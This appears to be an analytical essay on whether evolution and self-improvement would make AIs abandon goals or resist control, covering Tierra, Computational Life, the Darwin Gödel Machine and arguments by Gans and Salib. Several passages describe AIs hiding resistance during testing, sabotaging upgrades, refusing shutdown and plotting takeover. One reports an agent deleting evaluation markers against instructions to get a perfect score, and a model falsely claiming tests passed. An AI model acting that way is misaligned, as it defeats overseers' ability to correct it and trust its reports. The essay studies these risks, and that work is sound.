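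AI development differs from biological evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can replace an entire design instead of making many small changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents do the selecting, with some idea of what they want.

By one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most choose their own mates. In 2025, Boudry judged that AI was still domesticated, since people decided which systems to develop and release. An AI could write its successor's code and do most of the research, yet remain domesticated if people could reject the result.

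But domesticated AIs needn't be safe. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army may want deadly machines. The outcome depends on who or what selects:

| Who selects? | Which systems multiply? | Which traits does this favour? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, customers and regulators | Those that people buy, copy and approve | Usefulness and visible obedience |
| An AI choosing its own successors | Those it expects to serve its present goal | Ability and loyalty to that goal |
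| Nobody | Those that survive and copy themselves | Persistence and skill at gaining resources |

None of these selectors automatically favours care for successors. Customers have no obvious reason to want it. An AI might choose a caring successor if this served its goal. Care might also spread without a selector if protected successors survived more often.

### What customers and developers can see

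Fierce competition between companies doesn't have to produce dangerous products. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers and regulators wanted safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy despite early fears that competition would erode safety. They add that even hostile governments have no use for AIs that disobey them.

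These examples show that competition can favour safety, but AI may be a harder case. A plane crash is obvious, and the airline's customers are among the victims. An AI's customers might benefit from deception that harms somebody else, or they might not discover the harm for years. Boudry and Friederich accept that general-purpose AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor, which makes it harder to regulate.

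They also accept that developers don't fully understand how AIs work inside, but breeders shaped animals and crops for centuries without knowing about genes. Breeders sometimes got it wrong, as with poisonous potatoes. Still, they had a purpose, so their selection wasn't blind in the way that favours selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can select only for "external and visible characters". This limit is a serious problem if an AI can behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Suppose the resisters in the earlier example hide their resistance so well that developers retrain only one in twenty of their copies. In a population of these resisters and obedient agents, the resisters' share then settles at 70% instead of 40%.

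Hendrycks found a human parallel in the work of anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, so the argument risks being circular. For natural selection to explain the result, selfishness would have to increase slightly over many generations, and developers would have to miss the trend or fail to correct it each time. This is a good objection to the idea that deception explains where selfishness comes from, but it has little force if selfishness first arises as an accident of training. A paperclip maker could also hide its aim simply because being discovered would lead to fewer paperclips.

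### Would developers weed out fanatical maximisers?

Some critics of the paperclip story argue that selection would prevent a "fanatical maximiser" from becoming powerful. This is their term for an AI that has a fixed goal and will do anything to achieve it as fully as possible. They assume that AI improves fairly slowly and that taking over the world is difficult.

Suppose a factory plans to replace an AI that makes red paint with a new version that makes blue paint. A fanatical red-paint maximiser would regard this as a disaster and might sabotage the upgrade, even with little chance of success. If it failed, its developers would delete it. An AI without a fixed goal would accept the change, and its successors would gain more computing power and better software. Over many upgrades, developers would therefore select for AIs without fixed goals.

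The same applies to violence. An AI might get away with small, hidden misdeeds, but larger ones would make people shut it down. Only a complete takeover would benefit the AI, and one that learned by trial and error would have to get through many failures first. Plotting a takeover would also take time and computing power that a rival could use for its job.

This argument works well against maximisers that act too early. But a maximiser that planned ahead could see the same danger and cooperate until it was strong enough to win. The blue-paint upgrade would still give it a reason to act, unless it expected to recover its old goal later. Frequent changes of goal would therefore be especially useful for exposing fanatics. The argument also fails if the people in charge reward ruthlessness. A dictator might repeatedly promote the AI that wins wars most brutally, and a company might ignore crimes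 that raise its share price.

If the critics are right, selection will remove the narrow goal, but for almost the opposite reason to the one in the original objection. The surviving AIs would let people switch them off and replace them with something different, rather than put their own successors first.

### Hall's case for cooperation

J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, also expected evolution to apply to AIs. He thought that in the long run nearly all of them would behave in ways that led to more AIs like themselves, even if that only meant "being useful so people will buy more of them". But he was much more hopeful than Hendrycks about the results.

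Hall relied partly on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. A program called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. When agents can recognise one another, cooperators can prosper by dealing with each other. AIs could keep track of far more partners than people can, and might let others inspect their code to prove they would keep a promise. They could also expect to live indefinitely, which would give them more to lose from a bad reputation.

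He added an economic reason for AIs to cooperate with people. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In eight hours, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him 12 widgets for his doohickeys. You now have 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours to make. On this reasoning, AIs would benefit from trading with people even if the AIs were better at everything.

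This argument assumes that Joe keeps his workshop and that you can't copy yourself. An AI could put a copy in Joe's place and make 32 doohickeys a day there instead of eight, without giving up any widgets. Trading with Joe would save the AI half an hour, but it would gain far more by taking his workshop. People would need laws or power of their own to make trade the better option for the AI.

Hall recognised part of this problem, warning that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, so an early leader might have no need to cooperate. He expected corporate AIs to start out self-interested, but thought this could help because a community can reward and punish self-interested AIs. To keep AIs moral as they improved, he recommended starting them with traits they would have reason to preserve, such as understanding economics and being able to prove that they can be trusted. These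 traits might help AIs of similar strength cooperate, but they wouldn't guarantee that AIs would treat much weaker humans fairly.

### When an AI selects its own successors

An AI that escapes human control isn't necessarily subject to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that a self-improving AI could plan its own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to discard. They ask why a superintelligent AI would instead submit to a process as clumsy as natural selection.

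For a single AI, this is a strong reply to the displacement claim, because the AI will select against any drift it can detect.

The reply is weaker if there are many competing AIs. Each might choose its successors with great care, but selection between their lines could still be blind, because nobody would choose which lines grew fastest. One AI might accept slower growth to protect its goal, while another accepted almost any successor that worked. Boudry and Friederich recognise this kind of problem in markets, where companies' separate decisions can add up to an outcome that none of them intended. The same could happen among AIs unless they agreed to limit the competition.

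### When nobody selects

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) illustrates the fear of self-replicating machines with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but forgets how to stop it. When he chops it in two, both halves keep fetching water. If the brooms varied and passed their differences on to their copies, the ones best at escaping his axe would soon be the most common.

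Boudry and Friederich concede that AIs could come to seek power and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. Somebody might release such AIs by mistake or set up the competition deliberately, as in the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's imagined Robotic Park, where millions of military robots fight for control of a factory and the winners reproduce. Boudry later wrote that he and Friederich had met halfway. He now took dangerous evolution more seriously, while Friederich worried less about AIs evolving to be selfish but still feared other AI disasters.

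In this setting, the paperclip goal would last only if it did little harm to an AI's chances of surviving. The writer Jamie Freestone goes further and expects AIs to pursue paperclips only if this helps them persist. But a goal could last for a very long time if it took almost no resources, or if an AI reliably corrected it in every copy.

Freestone also suggests that people are safe from rogue AI as long as an AI's tasks have no connection with its survival and reproduction. But markets create that connection, because people keep and copy the AIs that do their tasks well. This selection would be reassuring if people could accurately judge the work and its side effects, but much less so if an AI could gain by appearing useful.

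Even strong selection might not protect people from a paperclip maker that was bad at surviving, because it could kill everyone before it died out. Freestone imagines an AI that gains immense power, destroys humanity, and then shuts down because nobody is left to run the power plants.

### One controller, many parts

A singleton has no rivals, but selection could still act on its parts, as in Arun's comparison with cancer.

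*The Price Of Not Being Cancer* points out that ordinary body cells still carry the machinery for unlimited growth. The body has to suppress competition between them, and Godfrey-Smith calls this suppression de-Darwinization. *Superintelligence is cancer* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same biology. Ruthless cells can outgrow their cooperative neighbours, but bodies made of restrained cells have survived as a form of life for hundreds of millions of years, even though individual bodies die.

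Parts of an AI could also work against one another without becoming like cancer. Hendrycks gave the example of the United States government in 2010, when one agency urged Americans to eat more cheese while another told them to eat less saturated fat. If a controller delegates work to other AIs, they might protect their own budgets or pursue their own versions of its goal.

*Deconfusing AI and evolution* includes an exchange about whether a controller could prevent this indefinitely. In the system discussed, each piece of hardware stores only a small part of the code, and the pieces are continually replaced. The complete code is therefore spread across the whole population of parts, unlike human DNA, which almost every cell carries in full. A critic asks why the AI couldn't store redundant copies to resist drift, and why there couldn't be one central controller with no rivals.

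Replacing hardware doesn't prevent a controller from checking what the new parts do. Suppose each rogue part makes two copies of itself and then wears out, and the controller removes 60% of the copies before they can copy themselves. Each rogue part then leaves an average of 0.8 successors, so the outbreak dies out. If the controller removes only 40%, each leaves an average of 1.2 and the outbreak grows. Selection would also favour rogue parts that were harder to detect, but the controller could improve its checks or redesign the parts, which a body can't do deliberately.

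A sufficiently capable controller might therefore be able to police its parts, and some drift in a few of them wouldn't displace its goal. The greater danger is that a rogue part captures the controller itself. If the yearly chance of this were one in a million, the original controller would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Three independent controllers with the same goal and yearly risk would have about a 75% chance that at least one survived. But if they could challenge one another, they would no longer form a singleton, and this extra protection against internal failure could bring back selection between agents.

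## What have evolving and self-improving programs done?

Researchers have watched selection act on computer programs for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two ways to set this up, one like breeding and the other like natural selection. In the first, a researcher writes a fitness function, a formula that scores every program, and the computer copies and varies the programs with the best scores. In the second, the researcher sets no target and lets the programs compete for memory and processor time, so the ones that manage to copy themselves become common.

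The displacement claim is about competition without a target. A 1991 experiment of that kind gave a clear example of programs losing a part they could do without.

### Parasites in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds a population of small programs. The biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first program by hand. Its 80 instructions only measure its own length, reserve a block of memory of that size, copy the program into the block and start again. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running for a short time. The memory holds 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 programs of the original length. Random errors occasionally change the code.

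Programs in Tierra find code by label rather than by numbered address. Ray (1995) notes that 48 of the 80 instructions do nothing when they run. Groups of four of these serve as labels. To jump to its copying routine, a program gives the matching label, and the system searches nearby memory for it.

The first parasites come from errors in these labels. One wrong bit can turn the label at the start of the copying routine into the label that marks the program's end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long instead of 80, so its offspring lacks the copying routine. This offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run each other's code, though not overwrite it. The short program searches for a copying routine and may find one in a full-length neighbour, which it then uses to copy itself. Parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of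 a run.

A parasite has 44% fewer instructions to copy than the original program. It has lost the ability to copy itself, which the original was built to do, but it still spreads because a neighbour does the copying. Berglas expected machines to lose paperclip making in roughly this way, except that paperclip making is useless to his machines and the parasite still needs to be copied. This limits the parasite's success, because if parasites replaced every full-length program, nothing in the memory could copy anything. Similarly, a machine that put its successors first might save effort by taking its designs from careful paperclip makers instead of doing its own research. It would grow quickly while those paperclip makers were common and stall if it crowded them out.

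Ray didn't score the programs in Tierra, and selection favored only copying. But the programs had no final goal to lose. They couldn't check a copy before it ran or predict that their descendants would become parasites. So Tierra shows that selection can remove a part that slows copying when nothing acts to protect it, but not whether a machine with the goal of keeping that part could do so.

Ray also had to make the programs easy to change. In ordinary machine code, he wrote, almost any random error produces a program that doesn't work, so he designed a language with only 32 instructions and the flexible labels. A self-improving AI might be more like ordinary code, in that most random errors would break it. Selection can favour the loss of a goal only if the error that removes the goal leaves the rest of the machine working. That is easiest if the goal sits in a separate file, which is also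 the design that best protects it from copying errors. An error in a goal that is spread through a whole network would more often damage the machine's abilities too.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Unlike Ray, who started with a program that could already copy itself, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program and cut it in half again. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, in a very simple programming language, but a running program could overwrite both itself and its partner. The computer never added or removed a string, and nobody scored them.

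In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole population, because many copies of one program compress better than noise.

The self-copiers came mostly from strings rewriting one another. Self-copiers that happened to be among the starting strings can't explain the result. The researchers ran 1,000 new populations for only 128 epochs, long enough for an initial self-copier to spread, and self-copiers took over in just three. Random mutation wasn't necessary either, since self-copiers took over about as often without it.

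Critics of the displacement claim argued that a pure replicator could only come from a mistake or from human designers. *Computational Life* shows that "mistake" has to be understood broadly, because a replicator arose from code that nobody had written for any purpose. How easily this happens depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, where a single byte can be a working replicator, replicators arose in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they managed to write by hand was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but still produced none in billions of executions. When the researchers inserted a replicator by hand, it often took over.

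A self-improving AI can build successors from the beginning, but chance has to produce a version that builds them and no longer has the goal of making paperclips.

A new variant with an advantage can still die out while it is rare. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one hand-written self-copier to a random population in their main language, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Often another string overwrote it first. The earlier model with two types of machine did not include this kind of luck. Suppose places are limited, nearly all the machines are paperclip makers that give up 10% of their growth, and the number of successors varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution). A single new machine that puts successors first then has only about a 19% chance of founding a line that lasts. If such machines appear rarely, chance losses will delay the displacement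 of the paperclip makers, but if they keep appearing, one of their lines will eventually take hold.

Selection sometimes favoured programs with extra code. In another version of the experiment, all the code was on one long strip, and the computer started running it at random points. The self-copiers that spread had a long stretch of code that did nothing, followed by a short working part. This padding slowed copying, but it made the computer less likely to start in the middle of the working part, which usually caused an error. Selection therefore kept a safeguard that used resources, much as it favoured the light check over no check among the paperclip makers.

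These experiments don't settle whether selection favors simple copiers over clever ones, which was one possible reason the self-improvement loop might stop. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an older system, Coreworld, in which copiers of just two instructions often took over, while a more complex, hand-written one died out because it made errors copying itself. But in their own Forth runs, one-byte copiers came first, and programs that copied the whole string then built on them. Cleverness had very little use in any of these worlds, since a program couldn't gain by predicting its rivals or designing a better processor.

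*Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the interpreter in *Computational Life*, which reads and runs the code, is fixed. The strings could rewrite one another but not the rules they ran under. As in Tierra, they had no final goal, so the takeover removed only noise.

### Programs bred towards a score

Most engineers who evolve programs want a particular result, so they use a fitness function. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, of digital evolution surprising the people who ran it. In one group of accounts, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researcher intended. Lehman and colleagues compare these cases to stories of a genie who grants a wish literally.

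One of their examples shows how this can happen with an ordinary fitness function. To evolve a stable gait for a legged robot, a researcher might measure how far each robot gets before it falls. Suppose one robot walks carefully for three metres before it trips, and another throws itself forward and falls after four. The computer will breed from the second. After enough generations, the population may be full of robots that are very good at leaping but can't walk.

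Here the researcher sets the score and the computer copies the programs, so a program gains nothing by trying to make more copies of itself. Stable walking is only the researcher's goal, and selection moves the robots away from it because the scoring formula left something out.

Some systems combine a score with open competition. In Avida, a successor to Tierra that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also describe, programs copy themselves and compete for room, but those that do certain extra computations receive more running time, which makes up for the extra work. Paperclip making could survive in the same way. If somebody gave the paperclip makers in the two-type model 15% more resources, they would leave 2.07 successors instead of 1.8 and overtake their rivals, who leave 2.0. With about 11% more, they would match their rivals. As in Berglas's argument, the paperclip making would last only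 as long as somebody kept rewarding it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The programs in these experiments changed by accident, but newer systems use a language model to rewrite code on purpose. They are named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help it reach its objective. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing.

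Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model together with the code that lets it run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores improve an agent's chances, and having many working children reduces them.
2. The parent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature for itself.
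3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems that require changes to existing Python code. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. These improvements also helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the new model, the original code solved 19% of the SWE-bench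 tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%.

Two comparisons are relevant to the first steps of the objection. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the modifying never improved, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest version. This also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made every later one harder. The full system could go back to an older agent or keep building on a weak one. Twice in the line that led to the best agent, a child scored below its parent but went on to have better descendants.

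So an AI that wants to improve quickly may have a reason to keep many versions of itself, and selection works on populations of versions. But the versions in this archive aren't much like rivals, because they run only when the system calls on them and can't take memory from one another. Zhang and colleagues chose how to score the agents, and an agent got more children by scoring well, not by trying to have them. The rule for picking parents even works against agents that already have many children. Taken literally, it makes an agent with a score of 50% and four children less likely to be the next parent than one with 30% and one child.

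The system also barely had a final goal to lose. The language model stayed frozen, so every agent in the line shared whatever tendencies it had. Self-modification changed only the agents' tools and working methods. Zhang and colleagues mention retraining the model as a future step, which is when problems with goals not written down in a file would begin.

A more basic feature of the design removes most of the conflict that the objection relies on. The agents' task is programming, and building a successor is also programming. An agent that gets better at its task should therefore get better at making successors, which Zhang and colleagues state as a key assumption. The same isn't true of making paperclips, because a machine can be excellent at bending wire but unable to design an AI.

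### Full marks without solving the problem

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to correct a fault. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes made up a command and its result instead of running a real one. In one case it reported that all the tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To measure the fault, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. An agent scored up to two points for never imitating tool use and for using tools every time it called the model. While the agents were modifying themselves, the researchers hid the scoring code from them.

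Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through legitimate changes such as removing made-up tool results from the text. Another reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. It had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program could no longer detect made-up results even if the model kept producing them.

The ordinary rule for picking parents would have favoured this agent. It threatened to displace the researchers' purpose, and this had nothing to do with successors. Like the breeders Darwin described, the researchers could select only for what they could measure. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding the scoring code from the agents made this kind of cheating less common but did not prevent it.

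The agent made a plausible-looking change to how it recorded tool use, and the change happened to stop the test from detecting what it was meant to detect. This doesn't show that the agent wanted a high score, but the result for selection would be the same whether or not it did.

### Good agents and good ancestors

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that agents that do well on programming tasks also have good descendants. This is the closest thing to a measurement of whether an AI that is good at making paperclips is also good at building other AIs that make them.

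The researchers compared their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as promoting the agent with the best test results and having it write the next change. Both SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine judge an agent mainly by its own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It divides the total number of tests the clade's members have passed by the total number they have taken.

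For example, suppose that agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 24, 25 and 26. Agent B passes only 20, but its children pass 33, 34 and 35. Together, B and its children have passed 122 of 240 tests, or 51%, compared with 44% for A and its children, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually modify B. It chooses partly at random, but follows these pass rates more closely as its budget runs out.

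After the runs, Wang and colleagues found the best score that any of each agent's descendants had reached, and calculated how well each method's estimates correlated with those scores. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than guessing. For their own method, they left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the estimate didn't include the score it was meant to predict. The weighted figures give more influence to estimates based on more test results.

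| Method | What it uses to predict | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The scores of its descendants | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.285 means that the agents' own scores account for about 8% of the variation in how well their best descendants did. A correlation of 0.778 corresponds to about 61%. So even when doing the job and building successors are both programming, an agent can be good at one without being good at the other.

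The size of the gap is less certain. It nearly disappears in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. Each method grew its own family of agents, so the rows don't compare predictions about the same agents. SICA also hit repeated errors on SWE-bench and stopped after using 45% of its budget. An agent's own score may be a weak predictor partly because it is noisy. An agent that can solve half of all tasks will solve four, five or six out of ten only about two-thirds of the time. A clade provides far more test results than one agent, so it would be a better guide even if solving tasks and producing good descendants were the same ability.

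The final agents improved, but only by a small amount. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine rose from 40% to 56.7% (34 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3% (32) and SICA to 50% (30). The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although some of the saving came from running tests and modifications at the same time.

The correlations are all positive, which matters more for the displacement claim than their size. Agents that were better at the task had a slight tendency to have better descendants, whereas the objection holds only if some machines become better ancestors by giving up on the task. The weak correlation leaves room for such machines but doesn't show that they exist. The agents also differed in how good their descendants were, not in how much they cared about having any.

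The Huxley-Gödel Machine behaves much like the patient paperclip maker. Wang and colleagues set its score, which counts an ancestor as good only if its descendants solve many tasks, so an agent with a thousand useless descendants would rank low. They point out that a system with this objective might first improve its ability to improve, neglecting the tasks for a while and returning to them later. They also prove that, under several assumptions, perfect knowledge of how well each clade (an agent and its descendants) will eventually do would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. One assumption is that only the final agent's performance counts, just as the patient paperclip maker gives no weight to when its paperclips are made. The tasks remain the goal through a long period of neglect because the score never changes and the agents don't control it.

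### How much can the agents rewrite?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could edit their own code but not the procedure for choosing parents or keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, and the earlier Gödel Agent also let the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Other researchers have kept to coding agents and varied the method of selection. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, uses what its title calls "comparative evolution".

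Some self-improving systems do not use a population. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a programming problem. If such a system keeps only its current version, selection would have no population to act on, but the system could still drift, as single agents did in the stock-trading tests.

An editable procedure for self-modification can speed up improvement without giving the agents control of the score. If they could rewrite the score too, they could do what the chess player does when it sets its own utility to the maximum, and the tasks would no longer constrain the lineage of agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate the rest and halt it. The agent that deleted the markers cheated by changing the record that the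 scoring program read, not the program itself, so a protected evaluator would also need its own record of what the agents had done.

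## Would an AI that cannot trust its successors refuse to build them?

Researchers told the agents in these experiments to improve themselves. An AI with a goal of its own might choose not to build a more capable successor. If it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goal, building one could be as dangerous for the AI as building the AI was for people. This is the strongest published argument for the blocking claim, and it doesn't depend on natural selection or a population of machines.

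### A paperclip maker in the jungle

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the paperclip story using the economists Piccione and Rubinstein's "jungle" economy, which has no markets. Each agent can take everything that a weaker agent owns. Using power uses up no resources, and the weak can't join forces. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always turn a little more of anything into paperclips, it takes everything in the only equilibrium.

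A new AI has no power, though, and has to spend resources to get it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. To become strong enough to rob the weakest *y* percent, the AI must spend *y*²/400 units. Robbing each extra percent gains the AI one unit, and even the last percent requires spending only about half a unit more, so the AI robs everyone, spending 25 units to take 100. If power required four times as many resources, the AI would rob only the weakest half, spending 25 units to take 50.

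The AI also has to rob weaker parties first and use what it takes to gain enough power to rob stronger ones. Gans noted that philosophers usually describe the AI as starting by persuading people or trading with them.

Up to this point, the model reproduces the familiar catastrophe. Gans then made two assumptions about how an AI improves:

- An AI can improve itself only by switching on one or more other AIs that have their own specific goals.
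- Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

His reason for the first is the division of labour. A specialist learns faster than a generalist, as Charles Babbage argued about mental work in 1832.

If the paperclip maker switched on an offspring that seeks only power, the offspring would soon become stronger than its maker and take everything the maker owns. The maker would then produce no paperclips, but it can produce some by staying as it is, so it leaves the offspring switched off. Requiring the offspring to hand over any resources it doesn't need for gaining power wouldn't help, because it would need them all.

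A research AI, by contrast, could work out how to turn wood into metal for paperclips but has no power of its own, so its maker can withhold resources from it. Like its maker, and for the same reason, it won't switch on a power-seeking AI. Gans concluded that the paperclip maker would switch on research AIs, acquire everything through voluntary trade and leave nobody worse off.

This is narrower than the blocking claim, because the AI refuses only one kind of improvement. Its research can continue, and a long line of research AIs might become extremely good at chemistry, robotics and predicting people. At least some of those abilities would very likely amount to power. Gans gave pulling down buildings for their metal as an example of a task for a power-seeking AI, but a machine that had learned to turn almost anything into paperclips would already have much of the necessary skill.

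### Why must the offspring want something else?

The model also ties what an AI is good at to what it wants, but a locksmith can be an expert at opening locks without caring about open locks for their own sake. Similarly, a paperclip maker could try to build an offspring that is very good at gaining power but wants it only for making paperclips. Such an offspring might still take everything its maker owned, but it would use it all to make more paperclips, so the maker would have no reason to object.

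Gans's own definition allows for this, because an offspring with the same interests as its maker poses no control problem. The problem arises when three conditions all hold: the offspring's interests differ from its maker's, it is stronger than its maker, and it wants more resources than its maker and everyone weaker own combined.

He considered giving the offspring the goal of supplying its maker with resources. The offspring would then have to decide when it had supplied enough. If there were any chance that its maker would need more, it would keep gathering power and refuse to be switched off, perhaps using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. This is a reasonable worry about an offspring with a sub-goal of its own, but it doesn't apply to one that wants paperclips as much as its maker does.

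So the result depends on whether an AI can pass on its goal. Gans accepted that if a single AI could learn, gain power and hold itself to its original goal, the catastrophe would return. He wrote that he couldn't determine in his paper whether such an AI is possible, and recommended that AI researchers and philosophers focus on that question.

In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a column for general readers, Gans (2018) described the first assumption slightly differently, saying that an AI has to rewrite its code to improve and so becomes a new AI. He said the reassuring result would fail if AIs could improve without doing this, or if they could solve the control problem "with perfect confidence". He thought the greater danger was a person who deliberately built an AI to acquire power. In his first informal account of the idea, Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy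 us?* (2017), the AI must also be 100% certain of keeping control before it improves itself.

The 2018 working paper had not been peer reviewed. Gans published the article under the same title in *AI & Society* in 2026. Interest in the argument has therefore outlasted the early criticism of its assumptions, but a formal proof can't show whether real AIs satisfy those assumptions.

### The steel AI and the cast paperclips

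Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, set out to reach a similar conclusion without those assumptions. He argued that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear one. (He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors, and claims only that a capable AI would act as if it had such states.)

In his simplest example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel. The steel AI starts taking apart the paperclip AI's hardware, and the paperclip AI tries to disable it. The steel AI couldn't collect steel if it were switched off, so it protects itself and destroys the paperclip AI.

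Salib argued that giving the new AI the same goal, the obvious remedy, can produce a rival. Suppose that only paperclips the first AI makes itself count toward its goal, and it copies this goal into the second AI. Each then wants to make the paperclips itself, and both need the same metal, so the second AI can do better by getting rid of the first.

Exact copies would have the same conflict. Salib expected AIs to have self-centred goals of this kind by default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does. An AI rewarded whenever anybody in the world made a paperclip would learn very little. But training might not produce such a narrow goal. If the reward depended on how many paperclips left a factory, an AI could also earn it by finding capable help.

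Now suppose that both AIs get credit for every paperclip, whichever of them makes it. Salib saw a further problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. An AI may learn in training to pursue something that usually accompanies the rewarded goal instead of the goal itself. The first AI might have earned its rewards by bending metal, and come to value bending. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in a mould is more efficient, earns large rewards for it and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI wanted bent metal rather than paperclips, and now has a powerful opponent that uses the metal for casting.

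Salib described an experiment that produced this kind of mistake. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world where each chest needed a key and there were always more chests than keys. It learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

He gave three reasons to expect misgeneralisation in capable AIs. First, many goals correlate with the rewarded one during training, so an AI is likely to earn its early rewards by pursuing one of the others. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones, just as people find it easier to decide what to eat than how to have the most descendants. Third, developers discard AIs that pursue the reward signal too directly, for instance by tampering with it.

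The bending AI can't easily copy its real goal into a successor, because that goal is spread through billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The ideal paperclip maximiser in the original thought experiment has an explicit goal, which cast paperclips would satisfy. Salib's argument is therefore much stronger for a trained AI than for the maximiser.

### Which ability would come first?

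The danger of building a successor will deter an AI only if the AI recognises it. Salib distinguished three abilities an AI might acquire: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor, which means ensuring that the successor shares its maker's goals. What the AI does depends on the order in which it acquires them.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Initial danger to people |
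|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk first, then the other two in either order | It waits until it can improve itself and align the result | Low |
| Improvement, recognising risk, alignment | It improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, recognising risk | It improves as far as it can | High |
| Alignment first, then the other two in either order | It improves as far as it can | High |

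Salib thought an AI would most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to align the improved system, since easier abilities should usually arrive before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that understanding and the ability to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many ways to build a capable AI and only a few that produce one with the intended goals.

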